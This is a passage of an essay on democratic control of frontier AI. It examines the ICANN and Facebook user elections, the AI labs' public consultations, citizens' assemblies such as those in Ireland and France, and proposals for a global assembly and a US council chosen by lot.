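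| UN Security Council | 15 states | It could order states to act against a threat to peace | Yes, if it is one of the five permanent members |
| US government | One state | Yes, with legal authority | Other governments have no say |

The American government has already used this power. Its export controls on Anthropic in June 2026 shut off the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide for 18 days, as Tucker and colleagues recount in their criticism of the preliminary report. A clerk in Accra who feared the models was briefly safer and a programmer there who relied on them lost access, but neither had any influence on the order or its reversal. Nighat Dad, a Pakistani lawyer who has advised the UN on AI, told Stokel-Walker that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them.

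Congress has passed no testing law, so an American with the same objection might not get her way either. But she can vote against the senators responsible, join a campaign and try again in two years. The clerk has those rights only against politicians who cannot stop the release.

### Wide membership without power

Wide membership still gives poorer countries a place to object, and a shared account of the evidence makes it harder for a developer's home government to deny a danger. Declarations without legal force, such as a statement from the 2027 Dialogue, sometimes lead to binding law, but this can take decades. The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and two binding covenants based on it took effect in 1976.

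A treaty between the United States and China could do far more for the clerk's safety, because the two countries host most of the computing power. But it would leave her dependent on two governments she cannot vote for. Either could abandon the treaty whenever it chose, so the treaty would fail Dahl's requirement that responsiveness be "continuing", even if it served her well at first.

One compromise would be binding rules among a small group of states that host frontier labs, covering the few dangers that cross borders. Any other government would have the right to demand evidence and force a decision to be reopened. Ghana would not get a veto, but its government could take the clerk's objection to someone able to act on it. The General Assembly can review the Panel and the Dialogue in 2027 or 2028 and could ask for such a right then. The United States would have to agree, and Oweke describes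 persuading the Americans to give the UN a larger role as "an extremely uphill task".

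## When private governing bodies held elections: ICANN and Facebook

The bank clerk in Accra cannot vote for anyone who could stop an American lab, and none of the AI bodies proposed so far would let her elect its members. Two private organizations with users all over the world have tried popular votes. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit that coordinates internet names and addresses, let internet users choose five of its directors in 2000. Facebook let its users vote on its rules from 2009 to 2012. ICANN later abolished its elections without asking the voters, and Facebook ended its votes against the wishes of most people who voted in the last one.

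### ICANN's worldwide electorate

ICANN began work in 1998, when the US government wanted to hand over the coordination of domain names without giving it to another government. The work is technical, but it includes decisions about who may run a new domain ending and how trademark owners can claim a name. The original plan reserved nine of the 19 board seats for individual users.

ICANN's first directors, who were unelected, wanted users to elect a council that would then choose nine directors. Nonprofit groups objected at a meeting in Cairo in March 2000, and the board agreed to let users elect five of the nine directly, one from each region of the world. The Carter Center, which usually observes national elections, describes what followed in its *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections*.

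Any individual with an e-mail address and a verifiable postal address could join for free. ICANN mailed each applicant a PIN, which the applicant had to enter online before voting. ICANN needed at least 5,000 members to hold the election and expected no more than about 20,000. By the deadline, 158,000 people had applied. A late rush, mostly from Asia, overwhelmed the server, and an unknown number of people gave up. ICANN refused to extend the deadline because it wanted to finish the election that year.

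About half of the applicants activated their membership. ICANN (2000) published the results by region.

| Region | Members | Votes cast | Turnout | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 321 | 130 | 40.5% | Nii Quaynor |
| Asia/Australia/Pacific | 38,397 | 17,745 | 46.2% | Masanobu Katoh |
| Europe | 23,519 | 11,309 | 48.1% | Andy Mueller-Maguhn |
| Latin America/Caribbean | 3,571 | 1,402 | 39.3% | Ivan Moura Campos |
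| North America | 10,694 | 3,449 | 32.3% | Karl Auerbach |
| Total | 76,502 | 34,035 | 44.5% | |

Each region elected one director, so a vote in Africa carried about 136 times as much weight as one in the Asia-Pacific region. The designers accepted this to keep one or two regions from winning every seat. They expected to restore the balance later with a single worldwide vote for the other four seats, but ICANN never held that election.

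A committee appointed by the board nominated 18 candidates. Others could get on the ballot with endorsements from 2 percent of a region's members, provided the endorsers numbered at least 20 and came from two or more countries. ICANN had first proposed 10 percent, which might have kept out every outsider. 161 people tried to qualify this way, and voters in North America and Europe each elected a candidate who had used this route. Auerbach, a fierce critic of ICANN, led with 1,075 votes to 771 for Barbara Simons and 725 for Larry Lessig, according to ClickZ's *The Election Is Over* (2000), and won after voters' lower preferences were counted. The election was therefore contested in Dahl's sense.

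The election also had serious faults. Candidates in Asia and elsewhere appealed to national feeling, and the Carter Center heard afterwards that a Japanese corporation and some Japanese government agencies had apparently solicited votes for a Japanese candidate. The voting software rejected about 2,800 members in the first twelve hours, though nearly all of them came back and voted. The Carter Center considered the election open and competitive, but found it virtually impossible to judge the integrity of the voters' list. Its observer had sat on the committee that designed the election, so his criticism is more credible than his praise.

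### Why ICANN stopped holding elections

The board asked a committee led by Carl Bildt, a former prime minister of Sweden, to study what should come next. The ICANN At-Large Study Committee's *Final Report on ICANN At-Large Membership* (2001) rejected another election based on e-mail addresses. It argued that voters from one country could capture one, that the organization could not prevent fraud with even moderate confidence, and that checking identities by mail might ruin ICANN's finances. The fraud objection would be stronger today, since one person can use AI agents to open and run thousands of accounts.

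Bildt's committee wanted individuals who owned domain names to pay a membership fee and elect six of the 19 directors. Wagner (2001), in *ICANN Stifling Public's Voice?*, reported the objection that this plan would leave out ordinary users. A rival study by nonprofit groups and academics, announced in *NAIS Report Released* (Courtney, 2001), supported letting e-mail users elect half the board.

The committee noticed that directors whom users had not elected could use their majority to abolish the users' seats. It thought the board was unlikely to split so sharply, but still recommended requiring more than a simple majority for such a change. In 2002, the board decided against further elections and then adopted new bylaws that removed the elected seats. ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, had argued that the organization needed the support of governments and that worldwide online elections were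 unworkable. None of the five elected directors ever had to stand for re-election, so voters never had a chance to remove them.

As one of 19 directors, Auerbach could not change ICANN's policy, but his election gave him access to corporate records that outside critics could not see. ICANN's management put conditions on that access, so he sued, and in 2002 a California court upheld his right as a director to inspect the records.

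A nominating committee now fills eight of the 16 voting seats on the board. Users have an At-Large Advisory Committee, which chooses one director, and anyone can comment on proposals. Comments seem to be a poor substitute for votes. *A Study on Public Participation in ICANN*, by Palfrey, Chen and colleagues, reviewed about 100,000 online postings and found no strong correlation between comments for or against a proposal and the board's decision. The board may sometimes have been right to ignore comments, since a few enthusiasts can dominate a forum. Six people wrote more than half of the posts on the Bildt committee's forum.

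### The Empowered Community

Until 2016, ICANN ran the central records of the internet's names and numbers under a contract that gave the US government some control over it. When the contract ended, ICANN created the Empowered Community to take over part of the government's oversight role. Its members are five groups within ICANN that represent the regional registries for internet addresses, the managers of country domains such as .uk, businesses and nonprofits concerned with domains such as .com, individual users, and governments.

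ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2022) give the Empowered Community the right to reject budgets, plans and ordinary changes to the bylaws. It can also remove individual directors or recall everyone on the board except the president, and it can go to court to enforce these rights. Rejecting a budget takes several steps:

1. An individual petitions one of the five groups, which has to accept the petition within 21 days of the board's notice.
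2. The group has seven more days to win the support of a second group.
3. ICANN holds a public forum, which its directors and staff are expected to attend.
4. Each group then has 21 days to support the petition, object or abstain. The budget falls if at least four groups support the petition and no more than one objects.

An ordinary bylaw change fails if three groups oppose it. To recall the board, four groups must support the recall and no more than one may object. BTW Media's *The Empowered Community That Is Not a Member* explains that a director chosen by one of the groups can lose the seat only by a three-quarters vote within that group.

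These thresholds stop domain sellers or governments from blocking the budget to force concessions, but they also make it hard for users to challenge the board. In May 2026, the board approved a bylaw change that allowed it to keep suspending outside reviews, including a review of the board's own accountability. The Number Resource Organization's *Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community* (2026) describes the change as a temporary pause. The At-Large Advisory Committee's *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) notes that the last accountability review reported in May 2020 and the next might not report until September 2029.

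No other group supported the users' petition, so it ended on June 9 without a forum, according to the Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026). BTW Media reports that the address registries declined partly because nobody in their communities had written in to support it. The country-domain managers had refused to back a similar petition in 2025. They shared the concern about delay but wanted to redesign the reviews first.

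The Empowered Community uses its power to approve changes to ICANN's most important bylaws, most recently in July 2026. Its power over budgets looks more like a formality. Domain Incite's *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal* describes it as rubber-stamping, and ICANN's 2026 correspondence log shows that the deadlines for challenging two budgets and a five-year plan passed without a petition.

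California's attorney general, an elected official who oversees the state's nonprofits, may have had more effect on ICANN. In April 2020, he urged ICANN to reject the sale of the .org registry to a private equity firm. ICANN rejected the sale two weeks later, though thousands of nonprofits had also protested against it.

### Facebook's 30 percent rule

Facebook began holding votes after users revolted against a February 2009 change to its terms of service. It promised a vote on any later change that drew more than 7,000 comments. The result would bind the company only if 30 percent of active users took part.

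| Vote | Ballots | Approximate number of users | Ballots needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | More than 600,000 | 200 million | 60 million | Most voters backed the new rules, and Facebook adopted them |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 900 million | 270 million | Most voters preferred the old rules, but Facebook adopted the new ones |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 1 billion | 300 million | 88 percent preferred the old rules, but Facebook adopted the new ones |

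In 2009, Facebook waived the turnout threshold and treated the result as valid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reported that Facebook also promised to lower the threshold for future votes, but it never did. In both 2012 votes, when users opposed its proposals, Facebook applied the threshold strictly. Researchers had called the first vote "democracy theatre", and this record supports that description.

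Facebook's December 2012 proposal was to end user voting. The company argued that the system rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. ABC News' *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012) reports 589,141 votes for keeping the existing rules and 79,731 for the changes. The tally does not measure support for voting alone, because the changes also let Facebook share data with companies it owned, such as Instagram, and many people may have opposed them for that reason.

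### Indifference or bad design?

Turnout in Facebook's final vote was less than a tenth of one percent, even though the company had told users about the vote by e-mail and in their news feeds, according to Schrage's *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012). Most users probably did not care much about the vote, since casting a ballot took little effort. But choosing how to vote meant comparing two sets of long legal documents within a week, and the company had ignored the previous result, so even someone who cared a great deal about privacy could sensibly have stayed away.

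The threshold was also out of reach, because Facebook needed 300 million ballots, more than twice as many as Americans had cast in the presidential election a month earlier. Thresholds like this also reward supporters of a change for not voting. Suppose 29 percent of users vote against a change and nobody votes for it. The company can go ahead because turnout is too low. If another 2 percent vote for the change, turnout reaches 31 percent, the result becomes binding and the change fails. The company also benefits when users don't hear about the vote.

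ICANN's turnout of 45 percent looks much better, mainly because it was calculated only from people who had activated their membership. The Bildt committee put the number of internet users at about 400 million, so fewer than one in 10,000 had voted. Applied to all internet users, Facebook's rule would have required 120 million voters.

Neither figure shows what non-voters wanted, and a random sample could measure that better. Low turnout is a good reason to doubt that voters are typical of everyone else, but it does little to justify letting management decide instead. Most public elections have no minimum turnout. An American senator, for example, takes office however few people vote.

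### Electing directors or removing them

On paper, the Empowered Community's power to remove directors looks stronger than any power ICANN's voters had. The other 14 directors could always outvote the five whom users elected in 2000, whereas the Empowered Community can dismiss the whole board except the president. This power is also harder to abolish, because the board would have to propose a change to the most protected part of the bylaws and at least three of the community's five groups would have to agree. That requirement corrects the weakness that let the board end the elections in 2002. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could copy this protection by giving outside groups a veto over changes to its charter.

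But the power to remove directors gives the public control only if the public controls the people who hold that power. Internet users cannot vote to remove ICANN's directors, and the committee that represents users cannot recall the board on its own. Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation have the same limitation, because their members choose their own successors. ICANN's election let far more people vote, but only for a minority of the seats. An AI body could combine broad elections with the power of removal by letting voters elect the people who can remove directors.

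An electorate for frontier AI would be harder to define than ICANN's or Facebook's. ICANN could reasonably start with people who used the internet, and Facebook with people who had accounts. A vote among a chatbot's customers would leave out everyone else the chatbot affects.

### An elected board would not own the models

Even a well-designed election would give voters less power over AI than ICANN's voters could have had over domain names, because a lab could leave an AI standards body more easily than a registry could leave ICANN. Both bodies depend on voluntary cooperation, but a registry that left ICANN's system would lose its place in the list that computers use to find websites, and most people could no longer reach its domains. A lab that left an AI standards body would still have its model, its computers and most of its customers.

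Facebook is a closer comparison to an AI lab than ICANN is, because it owned the service and let users vote only on the rules for using it. Users could not propose questions, and the company could withdraw the vote once it became inconvenient. A lab that let its customers vote on its safety policy could also withdraw that vote.

An elected AI board would therefore need a law requiring developers to obey it. In a democracy, voters already choose the legislature that would pass this law, so a separate election might not give them much more control than an agency with a good delegation chain would. People abroad, like the clerk in Accra, would gain most, but Congress would have to give foreigners a vote over American companies, which is very unlikely.

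## Public consultations by the labs and citizens' assemblies

Elections for an AI oversight body would need a law and an agreed electorate. A developer can ask a sample of people for their views without either, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all done so. Some campaigners want to go further and give ordinary people, picked by lot, a say in decisions about AI. Neither approach needs the high turnout that Facebook's votes never achieved, because a fairly small group can represent everyone else if organizers choose it well.

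### What the labs asked

| Project | Who took part | What the company asked | Known effect on a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's community forums, 2022–2024 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries, then more than 1,000 in each of two later forums | How to handle bullying in virtual reality, and later how chatbots should treat their users | Hard to trace |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Ten teams of researchers | How could the public help decide how AI behaves? | No direct one |
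| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | What rules should a chatbot follow? | One principle in a later model |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Which of four answers is best? | Some changes to its rules for models |

The company had the last word in every case.

OpenAI chose its ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000 to build a prototype. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes citizen deliberation, objects that the teams could only advise and that OpenAI kept their experiments apart from its decisions to release models. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale University who advised the program, complains in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) that the program never came close to what OpenAI's reach could have supported.

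OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the survey that followed. Participants read prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time. They differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

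The 80 percent figure is less impressive than it looks. The ranking model had learned from human preference data, so its rankings might have matched people's regardless of the Spec's content. If OpenAI compared the answers two at a time, random choices would have matched people's about 50 percent of the time.

Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, without asking the participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant. The reviewers sometimes had good reason to overrule the participants. For example, a participant who liked one persuasive answer about politics may not have considered what happens when a campaign generates a million of them. But OpenAI also picked the prompts, and it was least willing to change its most basic rules. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach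 to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and staff from across the company approve the final text.

Anthropic's project gave participants more freedom. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) invited people to write rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's, using an online tool called Polis. The researchers removed duplicates and rules they thought a model could not be trained to follow, such as a duty to report crimes, which left 275 statements and 38,252 votes. The result was a "constitution", a list of principles that a model learns to follow during training.

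Software then sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

The cutoff was about 0.72. If 95 percent of the larger group and 40 percent of the smaller one liked a rule, about 76 percent of all voters would support it, given the groups' sizes, but it would score only 0.38 and fail. A rule that 86 percent of each group liked would score 0.74 and pass. A large minority could therefore block a rule that most people wanted, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is not quite right to call the process a kind of majority rule. A minority too small or scattered for the software to treat as a group had no such protection.

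Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions they tested, such as disability, and did about as well at language and math. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas, but the public's put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities.

When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights from this research. The public had no comparable role in writing the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. Landemore reports that a small internal team wrote it, with input from the model and a few outside experts. In 2025, Anthropic had an AI interviewer ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for. The interviews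 left out everyone who does not use Claude, and Anthropic did not ask the participants to decide anything.

Meta ran its first forum with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The lab usually polls people, lets them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and then polls them again. The change between the polls shows how people's views shift after they hear arguments. Landemore considers the forums proof that deliberation can work on a large scale, but wants Meta to replace "one-off pilots measuring sentiment" with a permanent institution.

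All these projects were about how a model or platform should treat its users. None covered whether the company should train a more powerful model, how fast it should go, or who should be able to stop a release, so the companies kept control of the agenda.

### A review of 80 initiatives

The labs' projects are fairly typical of public participation in AI. The guest post *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, on the OECD's AI policy site, reports on a review of 80 initiatives that invited the public to take part in AI projects. According to the post, the vast majority consulted particular communities on narrow details and gave them no real power to decide. Sherry Arnstein's ladder of participation has eight rungs, from manipulation to citizen control, and the post places most such work on the middle rungs, which Arnstein called "tokenism".

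The post also points out that communities usually take part while developers are designing a system and lose their influence once it is in use. This matters for frontier AI because companies keep changing their models after release, so a group that approved a chatbot's rules in January may have no say when the company rewrites them in June.

The review covers all kinds of AI projects, many of them small and local, so it does not directly measure the frontier labs. The post's author also works on an alternative in which communities in Malawi and the Philippines would control data and decide on updates. The author acknowledges that meetings, travel and translation there cost more than AI budgets normally allow, and that community decisions can be too slow in an emergency.

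According to the Odyssean Institute's summary, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that more participation in AI uses a lot of resources and is the wrong response, and that it would be better to make ordinary government more democratic. This is persuasive where a government already has power over developers. The US government mostly lacks that power, so a better-run agency there would still have little to decide.

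The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* suggests giving participants power inside the companies. A council of experts and members of the public could hold a seat on a lab's board. With one of nine seats, the council would lose any vote in which the other directors all opposed it, but it could raise questions and see the company's papers, as Karl Auerbach could at ICANN.

### How an assembly chosen by lot works

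Sortition means choosing the members of a decision-making body by lot from the population. Ancient Athens filled most public offices this way, and many countries still choose juries by lot. A citizens' assembly applies the method to public policy. Its members usually meet over a few weekends and give advice.

Organizers use stratified selection because most people decline the invitation, so a simple lottery would not produce a representative group. They might write to 20,000 random households and get 1,000 volunteers, then have a computer draw 100 of them so that the group matches the census on age, sex, region and education. This stops retired graduates, for example, from filling half the seats.

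An assembly that matches the census can still over-represent some opinions. Suppose 30 percent of the population is very worried about AI and these people are twice as likely to volunteer as others. They would make up 46 percent of the volunteers, and a draw that balanced only age and education could give them nearly half the seats. Organizers can reduce this by asking volunteers for their opinion of AI and balancing the draw on their answers too.

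The members then deliberate by hearing and questioning experts with different views, discussing the evidence in small groups and voting on recommendations. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* reports more than 1,000 such processes worldwide.

At a recent assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, 40 residents met over three weekends to discuss how the county government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. They spent a combined 1,000 hours on the work, or about 25 hours each, far more than most voters spend on any single issue. But they were advising the county on its own use of AI, which it can change, whereas it cannot decide when OpenAI releases a model.

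### Ireland and France

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly shows how an assembly's advice can become law. In 2016, parliament asked 99 citizens and a judge to consider the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, among other subjects. After five weekends on the question, 64 percent of those voting recommended allowing abortion for any reason, which went further than many politicians had expected. A parliamentary committee reviewed the recommendations and supported repealing the ban. In May 2018, 66 percent of voters approved the repeal in a referendum, and parliament then passed a law allowing abortion on request up to 12 weeks.

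The assembly was one of several causes. Women's groups had campaigned for decades, and public opinion had already shifted since 2012, when Savita Halappanavar died after doctors refused her an abortion during a miscarriage. But the assembly gave cautious politicians a reason to act, and the referendum result suggests its members judged the public's views better than many politicians did.

France's Citizens' Convention on Climate turned out less well. President Emmanuel Macron set it up after the "yellow vest" protests against a fuel tax. Its 150 members, chosen by lot, had to propose ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the ministries. In June 2020, the members delivered 149 proposals.

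Macron immediately rejected three of the proposals, including a tax on dividends, and the government weakened many others. For instance, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the trip in under four hours, but the law parliament passed in 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours. The environmental news site Reporterre counted only about a tenth of the proposals as adopted unchanged. When the members met again to grade the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

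The government had some defense, since elected legislators are entitled to reject advice and the assembly's members did not have to balance a budget. Macron's mistake was promising not to filter the proposals when nobody could hold him to it. French voters could at least punish him at the next election, but a lab that ignored its own assembly would face only bad publicity.

Some governments have tried to make advice harder to ignore. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, an essay collection from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, includes a study of the permanent citizens' assembly in Paris, whose members draft proposals with the city. The elected council then votes on the proposals, so residents can see who rejected each one.

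### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Landemore wants to use lotteries on a far larger scale. Eleven days after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, she and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and first digital minister, proposed a worldwide citizens' assembly in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026). They start from the fact that several chief executives said they wanted to slow down and none could safely do it alone. American labs fear one another, as do the American and Chinese governments. American companies and officials also cite competition with China as their main argument against binding rules, which helps keep the race between companies going.

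Landemore and Tang think such a race is a stag hunt. In Rousseau's story, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, and a hunter leaves only for fear that someone else will. Many people instead describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

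A small example shows why the difference matters. Each number below is what one lab gains, and its rival faces the same choices.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab slows down** | 4 | 0 |
| **Lab races** | 3 | 2 |

If the lab thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, it can expect 4*p* from slowing down and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing. Slowing down is the better choice when *p* is more than two-thirds. So the lab will slow down without being forced to if it is confident enough in its rival. With several rivals, it needs more confidence in each. If one defector among four rivals is enough to ruin the slowdown, and each is 90 percent likely to keep its word, the chance that all four do is 66 percent, just below the two-thirds needed. If each is 95 percent likely to keep its word, the chance is 81 percent.

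If racing against a rival that slows down is worth 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and the lab should race even if it is certain its rival will slow down. Landemore and Tang reject this version because a temporary lead could ruin everyone, including the leader. Their reason is plausible if the danger is losing control of AI. But a government that thinks it can control the technology, and that a lead would last for decades, may put the value nearer 5, in which case no assurance that its rival will slow down would persuade it to do the same.

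Landemore and Tang argue that assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could provide some of the verification by reporting whether a lab is keeping to the agreed pace. But each lab engages its own evaluators and writes the risk thresholds they apply, so rival labs have little reason to trust the result, and rival governments have even less. The witness would be a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of the labs and national governments. On this reasoning, the assembly would judge whether the pace was acceptable, using the facts the evaluators supplied.

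The division of labor is sensible because how much risk the world should accept is a question of values, on which people from many countries have as much standing as engineers. An assembly could also give labs a common threshold to keep to. Without a common threshold, nobody can tell whether a lab has failed in its duty.

Getting the evidence to the assembly would be harder. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and a lab would be very unlikely to show such evidence to hundreds of strangers from dozens of countries. The members would have to rely on evaluators' summaries, so the assembly could be independent only if the evaluators were. The pledges also came from American companies and would give the US government no information about a Chinese lab.

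Allocating seats in a global citizens' assembly raises the same problem as allocating votes at the UN. If 1,000 seats were allocated by population, India and China would have more than a third of them and the United States only about 42. American officials might not consider such an assembly neutral, and they might doubt that members from China could speak freely. The bank clerk in Accra would have the same chance of a seat as anyone in California, which is more than any other body offers her, though that chance would be about one in six million.

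A 2021 global assembly on climate change is a small precedent. The organizers drew 100 locations at random, with densely populated areas more likely to be chosen, and local organizations then recruited candidates nearby for a second lottery. The assembly presented its conclusions at that year's UN climate conference, but governments had no obligation to act on them.

A global assembly on AI would start with no more power than that. Landemore and Tang do not want a world regulator, and in a true stag hunt they would not need one. Landemore's August essay proposed a worldwide "constitution" for AI, under which those who refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favorable terms for buying chips. These penalties might give a global agreement some force, but governments and companies would have to impose them.

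The August plan also depended much more on the labs. Landemore wanted chatbots to question hundreds of millions of users within months, followed by online discussions and finally by national assemblies and a global one that could replace the earlier results. She chose this order for speed, because no government can reach as many people as ChatGPT. She also warned that AI models have values of their own and could distort what people tell them. By September, she wanted an assembly independent of the labs. An independent assembly is more likely to win a rival's trust, but it raises the question of who would pay for it.

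Other groups have tried to attach deliberation to existing institutions. Connected by Data's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* sets out five options, including a panel of citizens to review AI summits and scientific reports. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI has sent the UN recommendations for its next Global Dialogue. These plans are less ambitious than Landemore and Tang's, but they have the advantage of a conference to report to.

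### The People's AI Constitution Council

Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, has proposed a national body with stronger leverage over companies, because some federal money would depend on its choices. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes choosing 100 Americans by lot for two-year terms. After three months of training, they would select three constitutions for AI models. A company that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three.

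The council would choose among finished texts instead of writing its own. Labs, nonprofits and universities could submit texts, as could any member of the public who gathered 100,000 electronic signatures. This would give the public a right to add to the agenda, which none of the labs' consultations offered. The Commerce Department's CAISI would analyze the submissions for missing parts and undue risks, and could later reconvene the council and suggest amendments.

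Frazier prefers a lottery to Congress partly because so many Americans distrust Congress that they would reject whatever it chose. His council would also fit into ordinary government more easily than a global assembly. Elected officials would create it, and they buy the products whose rules it would choose. They could abolish it just as easily, so it would depend on their continued support.

Frazier leaves the voting rule open, which could weaken the proposal. If each member had one vote and the three most popular texts won, any text with 26 votes would be sure of a place, even if the other 74 members detested it. Every lab could then adopt that text. Requiring 60 votes for each text would prevent this. The training material is another weak point because experts from government and industry would prepare it, and members who knew little about AI might not notice what was missing.

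A company could also give up federal contracts and carry on as before. Frazier thinks few would, and that private customers might come to expect the same standard. He may be right about companies that already sell to the Pentagon. But a constitution governs only how a model behaves. The council could require honesty from every model the government buys and still have no say over whether a company should build a model or how fast development should go. Landemore and Tang's assembly would address the pace of development, but it would have no contracts to withhold.

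### Can a lottery replace an election?

Frazier's council would work alongside Congress, whereas Landemore argues in *Politics Without Politicians* for replacing elected politicians altogether. Reviewing the book in *Can We Save Democracy?*, Nwanevu (2026) quotes her verdict that "electoral democracy is beyond repair" and replies that her plan would take power from ordinary citizens as surely as from politicians.

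Supporters of choosing members by lottery argue that it treats people equally, because a nurse and a senator's son have the same chance of being picked, while elections favor people with money, connections and confidence. But if Frazier's council drew 100 new members every two years, an American would have only about a 1 in 90,000 chance of serving during 60 years of adult life. Supporters reply that a country could have hundreds of assemblies, and that a single vote hardly ever decides a national election either. But voters can gain influence by organizing with others, which wouldn't improve their chances in a lottery.

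Lotteries reduce the influence of campaign money, because members who never run for office do not need donors. A super PAC like Leading the Future would have no campaign to support or attack. Lobbyists would turn instead to the organizers and expert witnesses, and perhaps to the members, some of whom might hope for a job at a lab after their term. Assemblies that last a few weekends are less exposed to this lobbying than Frazier's two-year council, because lobbyists have less time to build relationships.

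Assembly members would also know more than most voters. A member of a 100-person assembly has good reason to study AI evaluations, as well as the time and the chance to question experts, while a voter among millions has little reason to because a single vote will almost certainly change nothing. Schumpeter thought advertisers could manufacture the public's will, but that would be harder with people who had just spent 25 hours on the evidence.

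The main argument against replacing elections with citizens' assemblies is that nobody can vote the members out. Supporters answer that members leave soon anyway, and that politicians facing re-election often please donors or put off hard decisions. Both points are true, but a fixed term ends whether the members did well or badly. Members would face no penalty for an unpopular decision, and the people it harmed could not choose better members next time.

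Organizers also have a lot of influence over the result, because they write the question, invite the experts and run the draw. In 2018, Ireland's assembly discovered that a recruiter had found seven new members through personal contacts instead of at random. The German-speaking region of Belgium has the best solution to this problem. A permanent council of citizens, drawn from past assemblies, chooses the topics for new ones, but everyone else can only suggest topics. Parliament has to respond to the assemblies' recommendations.

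People outside the assembly could only try to persuade its members. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that this amounts to asking citizens to defer blindly to others. The members may resemble the public at first, but after weeks of study they think differently, and people who did not take part have no particular reason to agree with them. Supporters reply that assemblies publish their reasons, and that a referendum could follow, as in Ireland. A referendum answers Lafont's objection, but it does so by letting everyone vote, so it doesn't show that assemblies chosen by lottery can work without a vote.

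The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to sortition and deliberation, and too little to enduring publics. An assembly disbands when its work is done, so unlike a party or a union, it is no longer there to object if a government or company quietly drops its advice a year later.

A government by lottery would fail Dahl's test, because nobody could oppose the people in power and compete to replace them. Its supporters are in effect proposing a different test, whether a decision matches what the public would want if everyone had time to think. Lotteries are responsive in a way by that standard, because if the public becomes more worried about AI, the next draw will include more worried people without an election.

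A small assembly matches public opinion only approximately. If 55 percent of the public favors a pause, a random group of 100 will have a majority against it about one time in seven. More important, the public would have no way to correct an assembly that got it wrong, or organizers who had biased it. Opinion polls also follow the public's views without giving people control over their government.

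In *Democracy and Its Critics*, Dahl proposed a "minipopulus" of perhaps 1,000 randomly chosen citizens who would study an issue for about a year, with scholars to advise them, and then announce their conclusions. Another such group could help set the agenda. He wanted these groups to complement elected legislatures, not replace them.

Some AI questions suit this role well. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a forum post from August 2026, suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency and later judge whether institutions acted legitimately. Officials could then shut down a dangerous model within minutes, under limits that citizens had spent months considering. In Britain, a report publicized in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a standing assembly on AI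 and society.

The US Congress could ask a minipopulus whether the government should be able to block the release of a frontier model, and commit to a recorded vote on the answer within 90 days. Legislators could still reject the answer, but a single senator's objection could not prevent the vote.
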